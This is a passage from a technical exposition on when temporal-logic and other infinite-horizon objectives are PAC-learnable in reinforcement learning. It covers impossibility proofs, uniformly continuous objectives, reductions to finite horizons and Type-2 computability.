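| 0.000001 | About 1.6 million |

When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 1.6/p for this δ.

The bound is tight for these two worlds. Suppose a learner pulls N times, picks the right policy if it sees an exit, and guesses otherwise. It fails with probability exactly ½(1 − p)ᴺ. With 16 pulls, it succeeds 90.7 per cent of the time at p = 0.1 but only 50.8 per cent of the time at p = 0.001, which is hardly better than guessing without samples.

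The bound does not depend on the accuracy ε, so a policy within 0.49 of optimal is as hard to find here as one within 0.01. It does depend on the confidence parameter δ, and it rules nothing out once δ reaches ½, since a blind guess is right half the time. Adding levers extends the result to larger δ. Suppose the hall has ten levers and there are ten possible worlds. In each world, a different lever leads to the goal and the other nine lead to the pit. A policy's ten satisfaction probabilities again add up to 1, so for ε below ½ it can be ε-optimal in only one world. A learner that has seen no exit then fails at least 90 per cent of the time in some world, so even a one-in-five chance of success cannot be guaranteed.

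A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy hardly ever succeeds, so every policy is near-optimal. With any fixed deadline, an exit too rare to show up in the samples is also too rare to affect the score much. Without a deadline, the robot keeps pulling until an exit occurs, so an exit is certain to decide the outcome however rare it is. The whole score can therefore depend on an event that finitely many samples miss.

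Giving the learner a generative model doesn't help either, because the robot is already in the only state worth sampling. Querying the goal and the pit directly only confirms that the robot can't leave them, which is true in both worlds. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on exploration being difficult. A learner that can sample any state directly still fails, because the event it needs to observe is rare.

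### One number for all environments

In any particular hall, p is a fixed positive number, so finitely many pulls are enough. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the PAC definition requires a single N that works for every hall.

Suppose someone proposes a bound C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|). With ε = δ = 0.1 and the hall's three states and two actions, the bound is a single number, C(10, 10, 3, 2). If that number is a billion, let p be one in ten billion. A billion pulls then show no exit with probability about 0.905, so in one of the two worlds the learner fails at least 45 per cent of the time, which exceeds the permitted 10 per cent. If C grows exponentially or faster, the number is larger, but the same argument works with a smaller p.

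The theorem states only that a polynomial number of samples is not enough, but its proof rules out any sample bound that depends only on ε, δ and the size of the environment. Infinite-horizon formulas therefore also fail the looser 2023 definition. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) gives this stronger result for reachability objectives.

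A learner that doesn't fix N in advance and instead pulls levers until it sees an exit would never stop if both levers were dead, so it needs a rule for giving up. As with the two-state chain, when p is positive but small enough, any such rule usually stops the learner before it sees an exit, and the learner then has to guess. Even if it has collected enough samples for its own environment, it has no way of knowing that.

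### From one formula to all of them

The two worlds used for F *goal* also rule out a finite-sample guarantee for G ¬*pit*, since the robot leaves the hall with probability 1 and avoids the pit only by reaching the goal. If the pit contains water, they also rule out a guarantee for the gridworld formula F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water*. Proving the theorem requires such a pair for every infinite-horizon formula, and Yang and colleagues construct each pair from what they call an uncommittable word.

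A word here is a sequence of label sets. Take an infinite word made of an opening w_a followed by a loop w_b that repeats forever, and suppose it satisfies the formula. The word is uncommittable if there are a detour w_c and a second loop w_d such that the word

w_a, then w_b repeated i times, then w_c, then w_d forever

violates the formula for every i. However long the first loop has already lasted, one change of course reverses the verdict. There is a mirror-image version, in which the endless first loop violates the formula and every departure from it satisfies it.

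An example is the formula G F *a*, which means that *a* holds infinitely often. The word *a*, *a*, *a*, … satisfies it. A word violates it if *a* holds for the first i steps and never afterward, however large i is. Here the opening and the detour are empty, the first loop is the label set {*a*}, and the second loop is the empty label set.

To turn this into a pair of environments for G F *a*, we label the hall and the goal *a* and leave the pit unlabeled. A robot that reaches the goal sees *a* forever and satisfies the formula, while one that falls into the pit sees *a* only finitely often and violates it. A robot that stays in the hall forever satisfies the formula without reaching the goal, but this has probability 0. So the probability that a policy satisfies G F *a* equals the probability that it reaches the goal, for every policy in both environments. A learner that could find near-optimal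 policies for G F *a* could therefore find them for F *goal*, so it also needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples.

Other formulas need other loops.

| Formula | If the first loop never ends | If the robot leaves it after any number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| F *a* | Never *a*: violated | Then *a*: satisfied |
| G *a* | Always *a*: satisfied | Then no *a*: violated |
| F G *a* | Always *a*: satisfied | Then never *a* again: violated |
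| G (¬*request* ∨ F *grant*) | No requests: satisfied | Then one request and no grant: violated |
| F (*pickup1* ∧ F *pickup2*) | *pickup1* once, then nothing: violated | Then *pickup2*: satisfied |

The fourth formula means that every request is eventually granted, and its detour is the single unanswered request. In the last formula, the opening is the first pickup.

When the loops are longer than one step, the hall becomes a ring of states whose labels spell out w_b, and a chain of states spelling out w_a leads into it. The levers work only at the last state of the ring, so the robot always leaves after a whole number of rounds. If the endless first loop satisfies the formula, the goal side is another ring that repeats w_b forever, and the pit side is a chain for w_c that ends in a ring for w_d. In the mirror-image case, the two sides are swapped. The original paper misstates the length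 of one of these chains, and Yang corrects it in the thesis. The formula alone determines how many states the pair has, and p can still be chosen freely. All four inputs to C therefore stay fixed as p shrinks, as the argument about C requires.

### Why every infinite-horizon formula has such a word

The remaining step is to show that every infinite-horizon formula has an uncommittable word. A formula is finitary exactly when it is both a guarantee formula and a safety formula, so an infinite-horizon formula is outside at least one of these classes. Yang and colleagues show that a formula outside the guarantee class has an uncommittable word that satisfies it, and that a formula outside the safety class has one that violates it.

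Both proofs use the formula's deterministic Rabin automaton. A cycle in the automaton is accepting if a run that repeats it forever meets the acceptance condition, and rejecting otherwise. A cycle may pass through the same state more than once. Every infinite run eventually visits only states that it revisits forever, and the run is accepted if and only if a cycle through exactly these states is accepting.

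Suppose the formula is not a guarantee formula. The claim is that the automaton can reach an accepting cycle from which it can still reach a rejecting one. If it could not, there would be two possibilities.

- The automaton can reach no accepting cycle at all. Then no trajectory satisfies the formula, so the formula is finitary with H = 0, and therefore a guarantee formula after all.
- The automaton can reach accepting cycles, but from there it can never get to a rejecting one. Then the verdict is final as soon as a run enters a state on any accepting cycle. A finite prefix is enough to show this, so again the formula is a guarantee formula.

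Both possibilities contradict the assumption, so the required pair of cycles exists. The word w_a consists of the labels on the path to the accepting cycle, w_b of those around that cycle, w_c of those on the path from there to the rejecting cycle, and w_d of those around the rejecting cycle. Since the automaton is deterministic, it follows exactly this route when it reads these labels. For a formula that is not a safety formula, the same argument works with accepting and rejecting exchanged.

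For G F *a*, the automaton has two states, "yes" if the latest label set contained *a* and "no" if it did not. A run is accepting if it visits "yes" infinitely often, so the loop at "yes" is an accepting cycle and the loop at "no" is a rejecting one. The automaton can move between them in both directions. Going from "yes" to "no" gives the uncommittable word used above. Going from "no" to "yes" gives one of the opposite kind, a trajectory without *a*, which violates the formula even though an endless run of *a* from any point on would satisfy it. G F *a* has words of both kinds because it is neither a guarantee nor a safety formula. F *a* has only the second kind, since no later event can undo a visit to the goal.

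### Fifteen algorithms in the hall

The proof does not show how existing algorithms behave as p shrinks. Yang and colleagues tested fifteen of them, combining five published schemes for turning a formula into a reward, including those of Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA). They ran all fifteen in Mungojerrie, a software toolbox for reinforcement learning with temporal logic.

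The first test used the lever hall and the objective of reaching the good state. The experimenters tried five values of p, from 0.1 down to 0.001, and 21 values of N, from 10 to 100,000. For each algorithm and each of the 105 combinations, they estimated how often the learned policy came within ε = 0.1 of optimal. They repeated the learning process until the standard deviation of that estimate was within 0.01.

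For every p, the success rate rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N increases. When p is smaller, the algorithm needs more samples to reach a success rate of 0.9. The paper describes this growth as exponential. However, p fell by a constant factor of about 3.2 from each setting to the next, so a requirement proportional to 1/p would also grow by a constant factor each time and look exponential. The proven bound is proportional to 1/p, and rises from 16 to 1,609 as p falls a hundredfold across the range tested. The theorem does not depend on which description fits the measurements better, because the requirement has no upper limit as p approaches 0 in either case.

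A second test showed the same pattern. It used a grid with sticky tiles, where a move fails with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and traps that hold the robot forever. N ranged from 3,540 to 90,000, or to 150,000 for algorithms that had not converged by then.

The hall curves all reach 1 partly because the experimenters chose learning rates and exploration schedules that would make every algorithm converge within 100,000 steps. They could do this because they had set p themselves. A user in an unfamiliar environment does not know which of the five curves applies, or whether learning would take far more steps than any of them shows.

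### A concurrent proof for safety

In the same month, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) reached a narrower impossibility result. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* is mainly about translating formulas into rewards, but it also proves that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications.

In the paper's two environments, a robot stands on one platform and can step across to another, but it cannot return. One platform is safe, and the other collapses with probability q at each step the robot spends on it. The environments differ only in which platform is safe, and the objective is never to fall. The optimal policy is to stay put forever in the first environment and to cross at once in the second, and each achieves the objective with probability 1. Under a policy that nearly always stays put in the first environment, the robot will nearly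 always fall in the second, so for ε below ½ no policy is ε-optimal in both.

Their version of the guarantee counts mistakes instead of samples. The learner outputs a new policy after every step, forever, and N limits how many of these policies may fail to be ε-optimal. Suppose such an N existed. Consider the first 2N + 1 policies, and choose q so small that the learner will probably see no collapse while producing them. Its samples then look the same in both worlds. The guarantee would require that, with high probability, at most N of these policies are bad in each world, which allows at most 2N failures in total. But each policy is bad in at least one world, so there are at least 2N + 1 failures.

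Alur and colleagues attribute the missing guarantee to a lack of robustness, meaning that a policy that is optimal in a slightly wrong model can be far from optimal in the true one. In their example, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities yields a new optimal policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0 in the original environment. A learner may therefore estimate every probability to within one in a million, compute the optimal policy for those estimates, and still return the worst possible policy for the true environment. Discounted rewards are robust, so small errors in the model lead to small losses.

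Alur and colleagues state their theorem more strongly in one respect than Yang and colleagues do in their 2021 paper, since their definition already allows N to be any function of the size of the environment and the formula, the accuracy and the confidence. But the theorem's scope is much narrower. It shows that some safety specification is not learnable, and Alur and colleagues add that the proof also adapts to reachability. According to Yang's thesis, the theorem covers only the simplest safety formulas, in which every state must carry one of a list of permitted labels. It therefore leaves open whether some other infinite-horizon formula is learnable, a possibility that the argument from uncommittable words rules out. Alur and colleagues also consider only learners that act and reset, not those with a generative model, although Yang expects their proof to extend to generative models.

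### What the proof assumes

The impossibility depends on several requirements holding together, so a designer can escape it by giving up any one of them. The lever hall example shows what the designer loses in each case.

| Requirement | What a designer could accept instead | Consequence in the lever hall |
|---|---|---|
| The learner knows no lower bound on the transition probabilities | A known p_min | With p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, 1,609 pulls are enough |
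| The guarantee covers all environments | Only environments where success, if it comes, comes soon | A limit of 1,000 steps on the average wait excludes every p below 0.001 |
| The score is the exact truth of the formula | A deadline or a discounted reward | When p is tiny, all policies score nearly the same, so the guarantee holds but may not reveal the right lever |
| The user may demand any ε | The best ε the learner can certify | Until an exit appears, the learner can certify only that the value lies between 0 and 1 |

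The second row describes Asadi and colleagues' approach. Their parameter, the expected conditional distance, is the average number of steps a successful run takes to reach the target. In the hall, it is 1/p. The last row describes a 2019 algorithm that Yang and colleagues discuss. It runs for as long as the user allows, then returns a policy and an error margin, which is useless when it is as wide as 1, as it can be.

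A designer can also drop the time limit on learning itself and require only that the policies approach the optimum eventually. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, consider this kind of guarantee close to the best possible, because the remaining finite-time guarantees depend on quantities the learner cannot observe, such as p_min.

Adding knowledge of the possible transitions to the list does not remove the lower bound on N. A map of World 1 would reveal which lever leads to the goal, but a small change to the hall makes the two worlds' maps identical. Suppose an exit by the good lever leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to the pit otherwise, and an exit by the bad lever does the reverse. The best satisfaction probability is then 0.9 in each world, and a policy's two values still add up to 1, so no policy is ε-optimal in both for ε below 0.4,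 and the lower bound still holds. Published guarantees for learners that know the map avoid this bound by letting N depend on something else as well. In a 2014 algorithm that Yang cites, N depends on how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state, and in the hall that time grows as p shrinks.

The most serious objection to the theorem's practical importance concerns its requirement that the guarantee cover all environments. Programs routinely learn to balance a pole on a cart, although the objective, G *up*, is an infinite-horizon formula. Yang replies that these programs succeed in the benchmark environment, but that no algorithm could guarantee success on a planet with unknown laws of physics. Alur and colleagues suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible. The two positions are compatible. A designer who relies on such structure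 has a guarantee only if somebody can state the structure and check that the environment has it. Good benchmark results are not enough for either, because a finite test is likely to miss a rare transition that would overturn them.

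## Continuous objectives and why they are learnable

Discounted reward sums rewards over an infinite future, so no finite prefix determines its exact value. Researchers nevertheless had PAC algorithms for it long before anyone asked about temporal logic. It differs from F *goal* in how much the unseen part of a trajectory can still change the score. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 100 adds less than 0.0003 to the total, whereas F *goal* can still go from 0 to 1.

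In 2023, Yang and colleagues generalized this observation. An objective is PAC-learnable if the influence of late steps shrinks towards zero at a single rate that holds for all trajectories.

### When late steps hardly matter

Under Manna and Pnueli's distance, two label sequences are close if they share a long prefix. The same distance works for trajectories of states and actions. An objective f is continuous at a trajectory w if, for every ε > 0, there is an H such that every trajectory sharing its first H steps with w has a value within ε of f(w). f is continuous if this holds at every w.

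F *goal* is not continuous at the trajectory in which the robot waits on the start tile forever. That trajectory scores 0, but one in which the robot waits H steps and then goes to the goal scores 1, however large H is. Suppose we instead score a trajectory 0.9ⁿ, where n is the step at which the robot first reaches the goal, or 0 if it never does. Waiting forever still scores 0, and any trajectory that shares its first H steps scores at most 0.9ᴴ. This bound approaches 0 as H grows, so the new objective is continuous at that trajectory.

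Continuity allows a different H for each trajectory, which is of little use to a learner that must decide how long to watch before it has seen anything. Uniform continuity requires one H for all of them:

for every ε > 0 there is an H such that |f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ ε whenever w and w′ share their first H steps.

When there are finitely many states and actions, every continuous objective is uniformly continuous. This is a case of the Heine–Cantor theorem, and the argument that showed a single H exists for each finitary formula also proves it. For a given ε > 0, a prefix is unsettled if two of its continuations differ in score by more than ε. If no H worked for this ε, Kőnig's lemma would again give an infinite trajectory w whose prefixes are all unsettled. But f is continuous at w, so some prefix of w has continuations that all score within ε/2 of f(w). That prefix is settled, which is a contradiction.

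The finiteness matters even for discounted reward. Yang and colleagues define discounted reward as a function of a sequence of rational numbers, and remark that the domain of an objective is compact, which Heine–Cantor requires. But the space of sequences of arbitrary rationals is not compact. However long two sequences agree, the next reward may be 0 in one and arbitrarily large in the other, so no prefix determines the sum, even approximately. Fixing a finite environment and a reward function solves this, because only finitely many rewards can then occur. H and the number of samples then depend on the largest of these rewards, which is why rewards are usually assumed to lie between 0 and 1.

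For objectives defined over a finite list of labels, H does not depend on the environment. Two trajectories that share their first H steps also share their first H label sets, so an H that works for the label sequences works for any grid and labelling.

### Reducing the problem to H steps

By the theorem, every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable if we count only the samples needed. The learner has unlimited computation time and can query an oracle for the exact score of any infinite trajectory. How a program could find H without an oracle is a question about computability. Objectives are bounded, so we can rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

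The proof turns the objective into a problem that existing algorithms can solve.

1. Choose H so that trajectories sharing their first H steps score within ε/2 of each other.
2. Give each history h of H steps the score g(h), the lowest score of any infinite trajectory that begins with h. Then g(h) ≤ f(w) ≤ g(h) + ε/2 for every trajectory w that begins with h.
3. Treat histories as states. If the robot is in state s after history h and takes action a, the next "state" is h extended by a and s′, with probability P(s, a, s′). The learner samples this larger environment simply by acting in the original one, remembering what happened, and resetting after H steps.
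4. Pay nothing before step H, and g(h) at step H. The reward now depends only on the current state of the larger environment, as standard algorithms require.
5. Run a PAC algorithm for H-step rewards with accuracy ε/2 and failure probability δ. It returns a policy π that picks actions by history. After step H the robot can do anything.

Let W(π) be the expected value of g under π, and W_opt the best such value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

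V(π) ≥ W(π) ≥ W_opt − ε/2 ≥ V_opt − ε.

The first inequality holds because g never exceeds the true score, the second follows from the algorithm's guarantee, and the third holds because g is at most ε/2 below the true score.

The published proof differs in step 2, where it contains a small mistake. Yang and colleagues complete every history by repeating one arbitrary, fixed state and action forever, which can make the score too high or too low. Suppose one action truly leads to a score of 0.6 and another to 0.3, while their completed histories score 0.5 and 0.4. Each completion is off by 0.1. A learner with accuracy 0.1 may return the second action, which is 0.3 worse than the first. The total loss can therefore be three times the error allowed in each step, but the proof allows for only twice that error. The theorem still holds, because the proof can be fixed either by choosing H for ε/3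 or by completing each history with its worst continuation.

### The algorithm inside the proof

For step 5, Yang and colleagues use ORLC ("optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates"), which *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced for tasks that last H steps. Before each episode, ORLC works backwards from step H and computes, for every state and action, an upper estimate of the best total reward still obtainable and a lower estimate of what the policy for the coming episode will collect. It bases both estimates on the transitions it has counted so far. The policy takes the action with the highest upper estimate, so it favours actions that are good or little tried.

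The gap between the two estimates at the initial state is the certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in the whole run is further from optimal than its certificate. A learner can therefore stop as soon as the certificate is small enough, without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. Dann and colleagues prove that the certificate exceeds ε in at most

Õ( (SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε) · ln(1/δ) )

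episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. No transition probability appears in the bound, which is exactly what the PAC definition demands. Every algorithm needs on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes in the worst case, so for small ε there is little left to improve.

The guarantee holds for all accuracies at once. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this property uniform-PAC and notes that an ordinary PAC algorithm may behave arbitrarily at accuracies other than the one its user chose. The reduction to H steps loses this advantage because running ORLC for longer brings the policy closer to the best one for g, but g itself can be off by ε/2. A user who later wants a smaller error has to choose a larger H, which also makes the set of histories larger.

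### Discounted reward, worked through

Take a discount of 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1. Totals can then be as large as 10, so ε is one per cent of the range. The rewards after the first H steps add up to at most

0.9ᴴ + 0.9ᴴ⁺¹ + … = 10 × 0.9ᴴ.

Counting this tail as 0 never overstates the total, so we need 10 × 0.9ᴴ ≤ 0.05. The smallest such H is 51, or 55 if we choose H for ε/3, as the arbitrary completion requires. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises H only from 51 to 73. Moving the discount closer to 1 raises H much more. With ε = 0.1, H is 757 at a discount of 0.99 and 9,899 at 0.999.

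Treating histories as states makes the bound very large. With 10 states and 4 actions, each step has 40 possibilities, so there are 40⁵¹ full-length histories, or roughly 10⁸². Substituting that number for S in the bound for ORLC gives more than 10¹⁷¹ episodes. This still satisfies the theorem, which requires only that the number be finite.

ORLC needs most of those samples because it estimates transition probabilities separately for every history. The larger environment has about 10⁸² states, but its transition probabilities are all copies of the same few, because the next transition has the same distribution after any two histories that end in the same state.

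Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, exploit the repetition. Their learner first explores without using the objective. For each state of the original environment, it trains policies to visit that state as often as possible, then runs a random mixture of these policies and counts the transitions. States that no policy can reach with appreciable probability stay poorly explored, but for the same reason they hardly affect any policy's value. The learner then passes the estimated probabilities and the objective to a planner, a program that computes a near-optimal policy for a known environment.

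This works because of a lemma about history-dependent scores. Replacing the true transition probabilities with the estimates at a single step changes a policy's expected score by at most the size of the mismatch at that step, weighted by how often the policy meets it, times the largest possible score G. Summing over the H steps bounds the total error. The argument doesn't require rewards to depend only on the current state. The resulting number of episodes has main term S⁵A³H²G²/ε², where S now counts the 10 original states.

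| Method for the example | States whose transitions the learner estimates | Episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| ORLC on histories | About 10⁸² | More than 10¹⁷¹ |
| Lin and Zhang's exploration, then exact planning | 10 | About 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| ORLC on states paired with a step counter | 510 | About 3 × 10¹² |

These are worst-case bounds, so even the smaller two are not forecasts. The comparison does show that the learner can collect its data without going through all 10⁸² histories, although the planner may still have to do so for an arbitrary history-dependent score. If H grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, as it does for discounted reward, the number of samples is polynomial too, and the objective meets even the strict definition of 2022.

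The same exploration data can also be used for every H-step objective at once, including ones the designer thinks of later. This is consistent with the result that no learned model can be accurate for all LTL formulas. The proof of that result uses an adversary who sees the estimate and then picks a formula long enough to magnify its error. The adversary can't do that here because H is fixed before the learner draws its first sample.

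The last row of the table shows how to reduce the planner's work as well. Discounted reward depends only on the current state and step, so the planner needs just 10 × 51 = 510 states. More generally, if a fixed-size automaton can track everything in the history that affects the score, the planner can use the product of the environment and the automaton instead of the set of histories. Reward machines, which are automata that output rewards as they read labels, work this way, and *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) recommends them as a compact representation of rewards that depend on the whole history. Planning with reward machines can be exact and fast if the automaton is small.

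### Scores of 0 and 1

A formula gives every trajectory a score of 0 or 1, and an objective with only these scores is uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a trajectory determine its score. Suppose first that the objective is uniformly continuous, and apply the definition with ε = ½. There is an H such that trajectories sharing their first H steps have scores at most ½ apart. Since each score is 0 or 1, the scores must be equal, so the first H steps determine the score. Conversely, if the first H steps determine the score, trajectories that share them have equal scores, so this H works for every ε.

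The "if" half of the LTL theorem follows because finitary formulas are uniformly continuous and uniformly continuous objectives are PAC-learnable. The lower bound from the lever hall shows that no other LTL formula is PAC-learnable, so within LTL, continuity is necessary as well as sufficient.

The 2022 definition also requires a polynomial number of samples, and even the crude reduction meets this requirement. For a finitary formula, H does not grow as ε shrinks, so the number of histories, (|S| × |A|)ᴴ, is polynomial in the size of the environment. But the degree of this polynomial is H, and the bound for ORLC squares the number of histories. For "reach the goal within 100 steps", the bound is therefore a polynomial of degree 200 in the number of states.

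Yang gives a direct proof with a far better bound. It pairs the environment with a deterministic automaton for the formula, pays a reward of 1 when the automaton first enters its accepting state, and runs ORLC on the product. If the automaton has D states, the number of transitions is

Õ( (|S|D|A|H³/ε² + |S|²D²|A|H⁴/ε) · ln(1/δ) ).

This bound counts transitions, H per episode, so its powers of H are one higher than before. Its degree in |S| falls from 200 to 2. On the six tiles with five actions, the learner handles 612 product states instead of about 10¹⁴⁸ histories. D can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which the definition allows.

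The equivalence also means that no 0-or-1 objective can be continuous if it depends on an unlimited future. To keep some of the meaning of F *goal* or G ¬*water* in a continuous objective without a fixed deadline, the designer has to allow scores between 0 and 1, so that reaching the goal late counts for less than reaching it early.

### Learnable without being continuous

Outside LTL, an objective can be learnable without being continuous. Yang and colleagues prove this with an objective that reads a sequence of the letters a and b and rejects exactly one:

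abaabaaabaaaab…,

in which each run of a's is one longer than the last. This sequence scores 0 and every other scores 1. The objective is discontinuous there, because one can follow the forbidden sequence for any number of steps and then write a's forever, which scores 1.

They argue that the objective is learnable because no finite Markov chain produces the forbidden sequence with positive probability, so every policy scores 1 in every environment and the learner may return any of them. The objective is learnable, but not every policy scores 1, because their definition allows a policy to use the whole history. For example, a robot might have two rooms, labelled a and b, and always reach the room it chooses. A policy that counts its visits can then produce the forbidden sequence exactly, and it scores 0.

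Policies with finite memory cannot do this. Such a policy and its environment together form a finite Markov chain, say with n states. With probability 1, the chain ends up in a set of states that it never leaves and whose members it visits infinitely often. If none of these states has the label b, the trajectory contains only finitely many b's, and so differs from the forbidden sequence. If one of them has the label b, the chain has a fixed positive chance of returning to that state within n steps after each visit, so with probability 1 it does so infinitely often. But in the forbidden sequence, every gap between b's exceeds n from some point on. In both cases, the chain produces the forbidden sequence with probability 0.

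A learner can therefore return the policy "always take the same action" without using any samples. This policy gets the best possible score, 1, in every environment, so the objective is PAC-learnable as long as the learner returns a policy with finite memory.

The objective is no longer learnable if the scores are swapped, so that the sequence above scores 1 and all others score 0. Suppose the robot has two gears for moving between its rooms. One always works, the other takes it to the wrong room with a small probability p, and the robot does not know which is which. A policy that counts and uses only the good gear scores 1. But any policy must use at least one gear infinitely often, and if that gear is the faulty one, the robot eventually goes wrong with probability 1. A policy's values in the two possible worlds therefore add up to at most 1, and the argument from the lever hall applies,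 because the learner can only guess which gear is faulty until a slip occurs. The original objective is learnable and its negation is not, even though both are discontinuous at the same single trajectory.

LTL cannot express an exception of this kind. Any automaton that accepts at least one sequence accepts one that ends in a repeating loop, so no formula can single out the forbidden sequence, which never settles into a loop. The jumps in LTL objectives occur at looping trajectories, which small environments produce easily, and the uncommittable words in the impossibility proof are made of such loops.

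Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature that resembles their counterexample. They conjecture that their conditions cover most, if not all, of the PAC-learnable objectives that researchers have proposed, but they have not checked each objective individually.

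## Computable objectives and what computability adds

The learner for uniformly continuous objectives is given a horizon H and an oracle for exact scores. Yang and colleagues (2023) replace both with a program for the objective. If the program can approximate the score of every trajectory to any requested accuracy, a learner can use it to find H and to score its samples.

### Programs that never finish reading

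An ordinary program takes a finite input, halts and returns a finite output. A trajectory is infinite, and its score can be a real number with infinitely many digits. Type-2 computability, which Klaus Weihrauch's textbook *Computable Analysis* (2000) treats in full, extends the notion of a program to such objects. A Type-2 machine reads the trajectory w one step at a time and writes an endless list of rational numbers q₀, q₁, q₂, … as it goes. It computes the objective f if, for every w and every n,

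|f(w) − qₙ| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ.

The machine cannot erase what it has written, and it has read only finitely many steps of w when it writes qₙ, so qₙ must be accurate for every possible continuation. Equivalently, an objective is computable if there is a program that takes w and a number n, reads as much of w as it needs, and returns qₙ.

Without the error bound, F *a* would satisfy this definition, because a machine could write 0 after every step until *a* occurs and 1 from then on. The list converges to the correct score on every trajectory, but a reader cannot tell from a long row of zeros whether a 1 will follow.

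Yang, citing Weihrauch, notes that Type-2 machines can add, multiply and take logarithms or maxima of real numbers, but cannot decide whether two real numbers are equal or which is larger. If the approximations to two numbers have agreed so far, the numbers may be equal or may differ by less than the current error.

Discounted reward is computable. Take a discount of 0.9 and rational rewards between 0 and 1, where w[i] is the reward at step i:

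```
def discounted_sum(w, n):
    total  = 0
    weight = 1
    i      = 0
    while 10 * weight > 2**(-n):
        total  = total + weight * w[i]
        weight = weight * 9/10
        i      = i + 1
    return total
```

After i rewards, the remaining rewards together add at most 10 × 0.9ⁱ. The loop ends once this bound is no more than 2⁻ⁿ, so the computed total is within 2⁻ⁿ of the true value. For n = 5 the program reads 55 rewards, and for n = 10 it reads 88.

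Yang's thesis gives a similar program that uses a formula to calculate the number of rewards. The formula divides by the base-2 logarithm of the discount, rounded up to a whole number. The result of this rounding is 0 for every discount between ½ and 1, so the program fails at its default of 0.9. The claim that discounted reward is computable is still correct, as the loop shows.

### Why F *a* has no program

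No program can compute F *a*. If one could, its approximation q₂ would always lie within ¼ of the true score. On a trajectory where *a* never occurs, the true score is 0, so the program would return at most ¼ after reading some finite number of steps k. On a second trajectory with the same first k steps, followed immediately by *a*, the program would read the same steps and return the same number, which is more than ¼ away from the true score of 1.

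The argument has to start at n = 2 because q₀ and q₁ are easy. A program that always returns ½ is within ½ of every score between 0 and 1.

The same argument applies to every infinite-horizon formula, since each has a trajectory whose verdict can still change after any number of steps. A finitary formula is always computable, because finitely many label sets give finitely many prefixes of length H, and a program can store the verdict for each in a table. For LTL formulas, being finitary, continuous, computable and PAC-learnable are therefore equivalent. Computability and continuity can differ only for objectives with scores between 0 and 1.

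### Model checkers compute something else

F *goal* is uncomputable, yet verification software has computed with such formulas for decades. It can do so because a model checker takes a finite description of the environment, including every transition probability, and returns the satisfaction probability without having to score individual trajectories.

On the six-tile grid, for example, let x, y and z be the probabilities that the crossing policy satisfies "reach the goal, never touch water" from the start, middle and ledge tiles. The transition probabilities give

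x = 0.9y + 0.1z, y = 0.9, z = 0.9x + 0.1z.

The last equation gives z = x, and substituting into the first gives x = 0.9. Solving three equations is therefore enough to answer a question about infinitely many infinite trajectories. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the checker first identifies the accepting end components in the product of environment and automaton, then solves a linear program over that product.

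This works because the probabilities are exact. In the two-state chain, F *done* has probability 1 if q, the chance of leaving *wait*, is positive, and 0 if q is zero. A checker that receives q as a fraction can test directly whether it is zero. If the checker receives only ever better approximations to q, it cannot always tell whether q is zero or just very small, so it cannot compute the satisfaction probability even to within ¼. The uncommittable words from the impossibility proof produce the same jump for every infinite-horizon formula. The robot circles in the first loop forever if the levers never work, and leaves it with probability 1 if they work with any positive probability.

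| What the program receives | What it has to return | Formulas for which a program exists |
|---|---|---|
| The labels of a trajectory, one at a time | Whether the trajectory satisfies the formula | Finitary only |
| An opening and a loop that repeats forever | Whether the trajectory satisfies the formula | All |
| A finite MDP with exact rational probabilities | The best satisfaction probability | All |
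| A finite MDP with ever better approximations to its probabilities | The best satisfaction probability, to any requested accuracy | Finitary only |

Yang and colleagues rely on the second row in one of their programs, which completes a prefix with an arbitrary loop and passes the result to a standard LTL model checker.

A learner is in an even weaker position than the program in the last row, because an estimate from samples can always be far off by chance, whereas a Type-2 approximation comes with a guaranteed error bound.

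### Finding the horizon by trial

Every computable objective f is continuous. On a trajectory w, the program reads some finite number of steps k before it returns qₙ. It returns the same qₙ on any trajectory w′ that shares those k steps. The true scores f(w) and f(w′) both lie within 2⁻ⁿ of qₙ, so they differ by at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. Since n can be as large as we like, f is continuous at w.

With finitely many states and actions, f is then also uniformly continuous, so for every ε a single H works for all trajectories. A program can find such an H using the following procedure, which Yang and colleagues adapt from Weihrauch.

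1. Set n = ⌈log₂(2/ε)⌉, so that 2 × 2⁻ⁿ is at most ε.
2. Start with H = 1.
3. Run the objective's program on every prefix of length H and ask for qₙ.
4. If the program tries to read past the end of some prefix, increase H by 1 and go back to step 3. Otherwise, return H.

If the search returns H, the first H steps of any trajectory determine the program's answer, so trajectories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

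It remains to show that the search always ends. The program computes f, so it must return qₙ on every infinite trajectory. Each run in step 3 therefore either returns an answer or tries to read past the end of its prefix, because a run that did neither would also go on forever on every infinite trajectory that begins with that prefix. Suppose that for every H there were a prefix on which the program tries to read past the end. By Kőnig's lemma, there would then be an infinite trajectory on which the program keeps reading and never returns qₙ, which is a contradiction.

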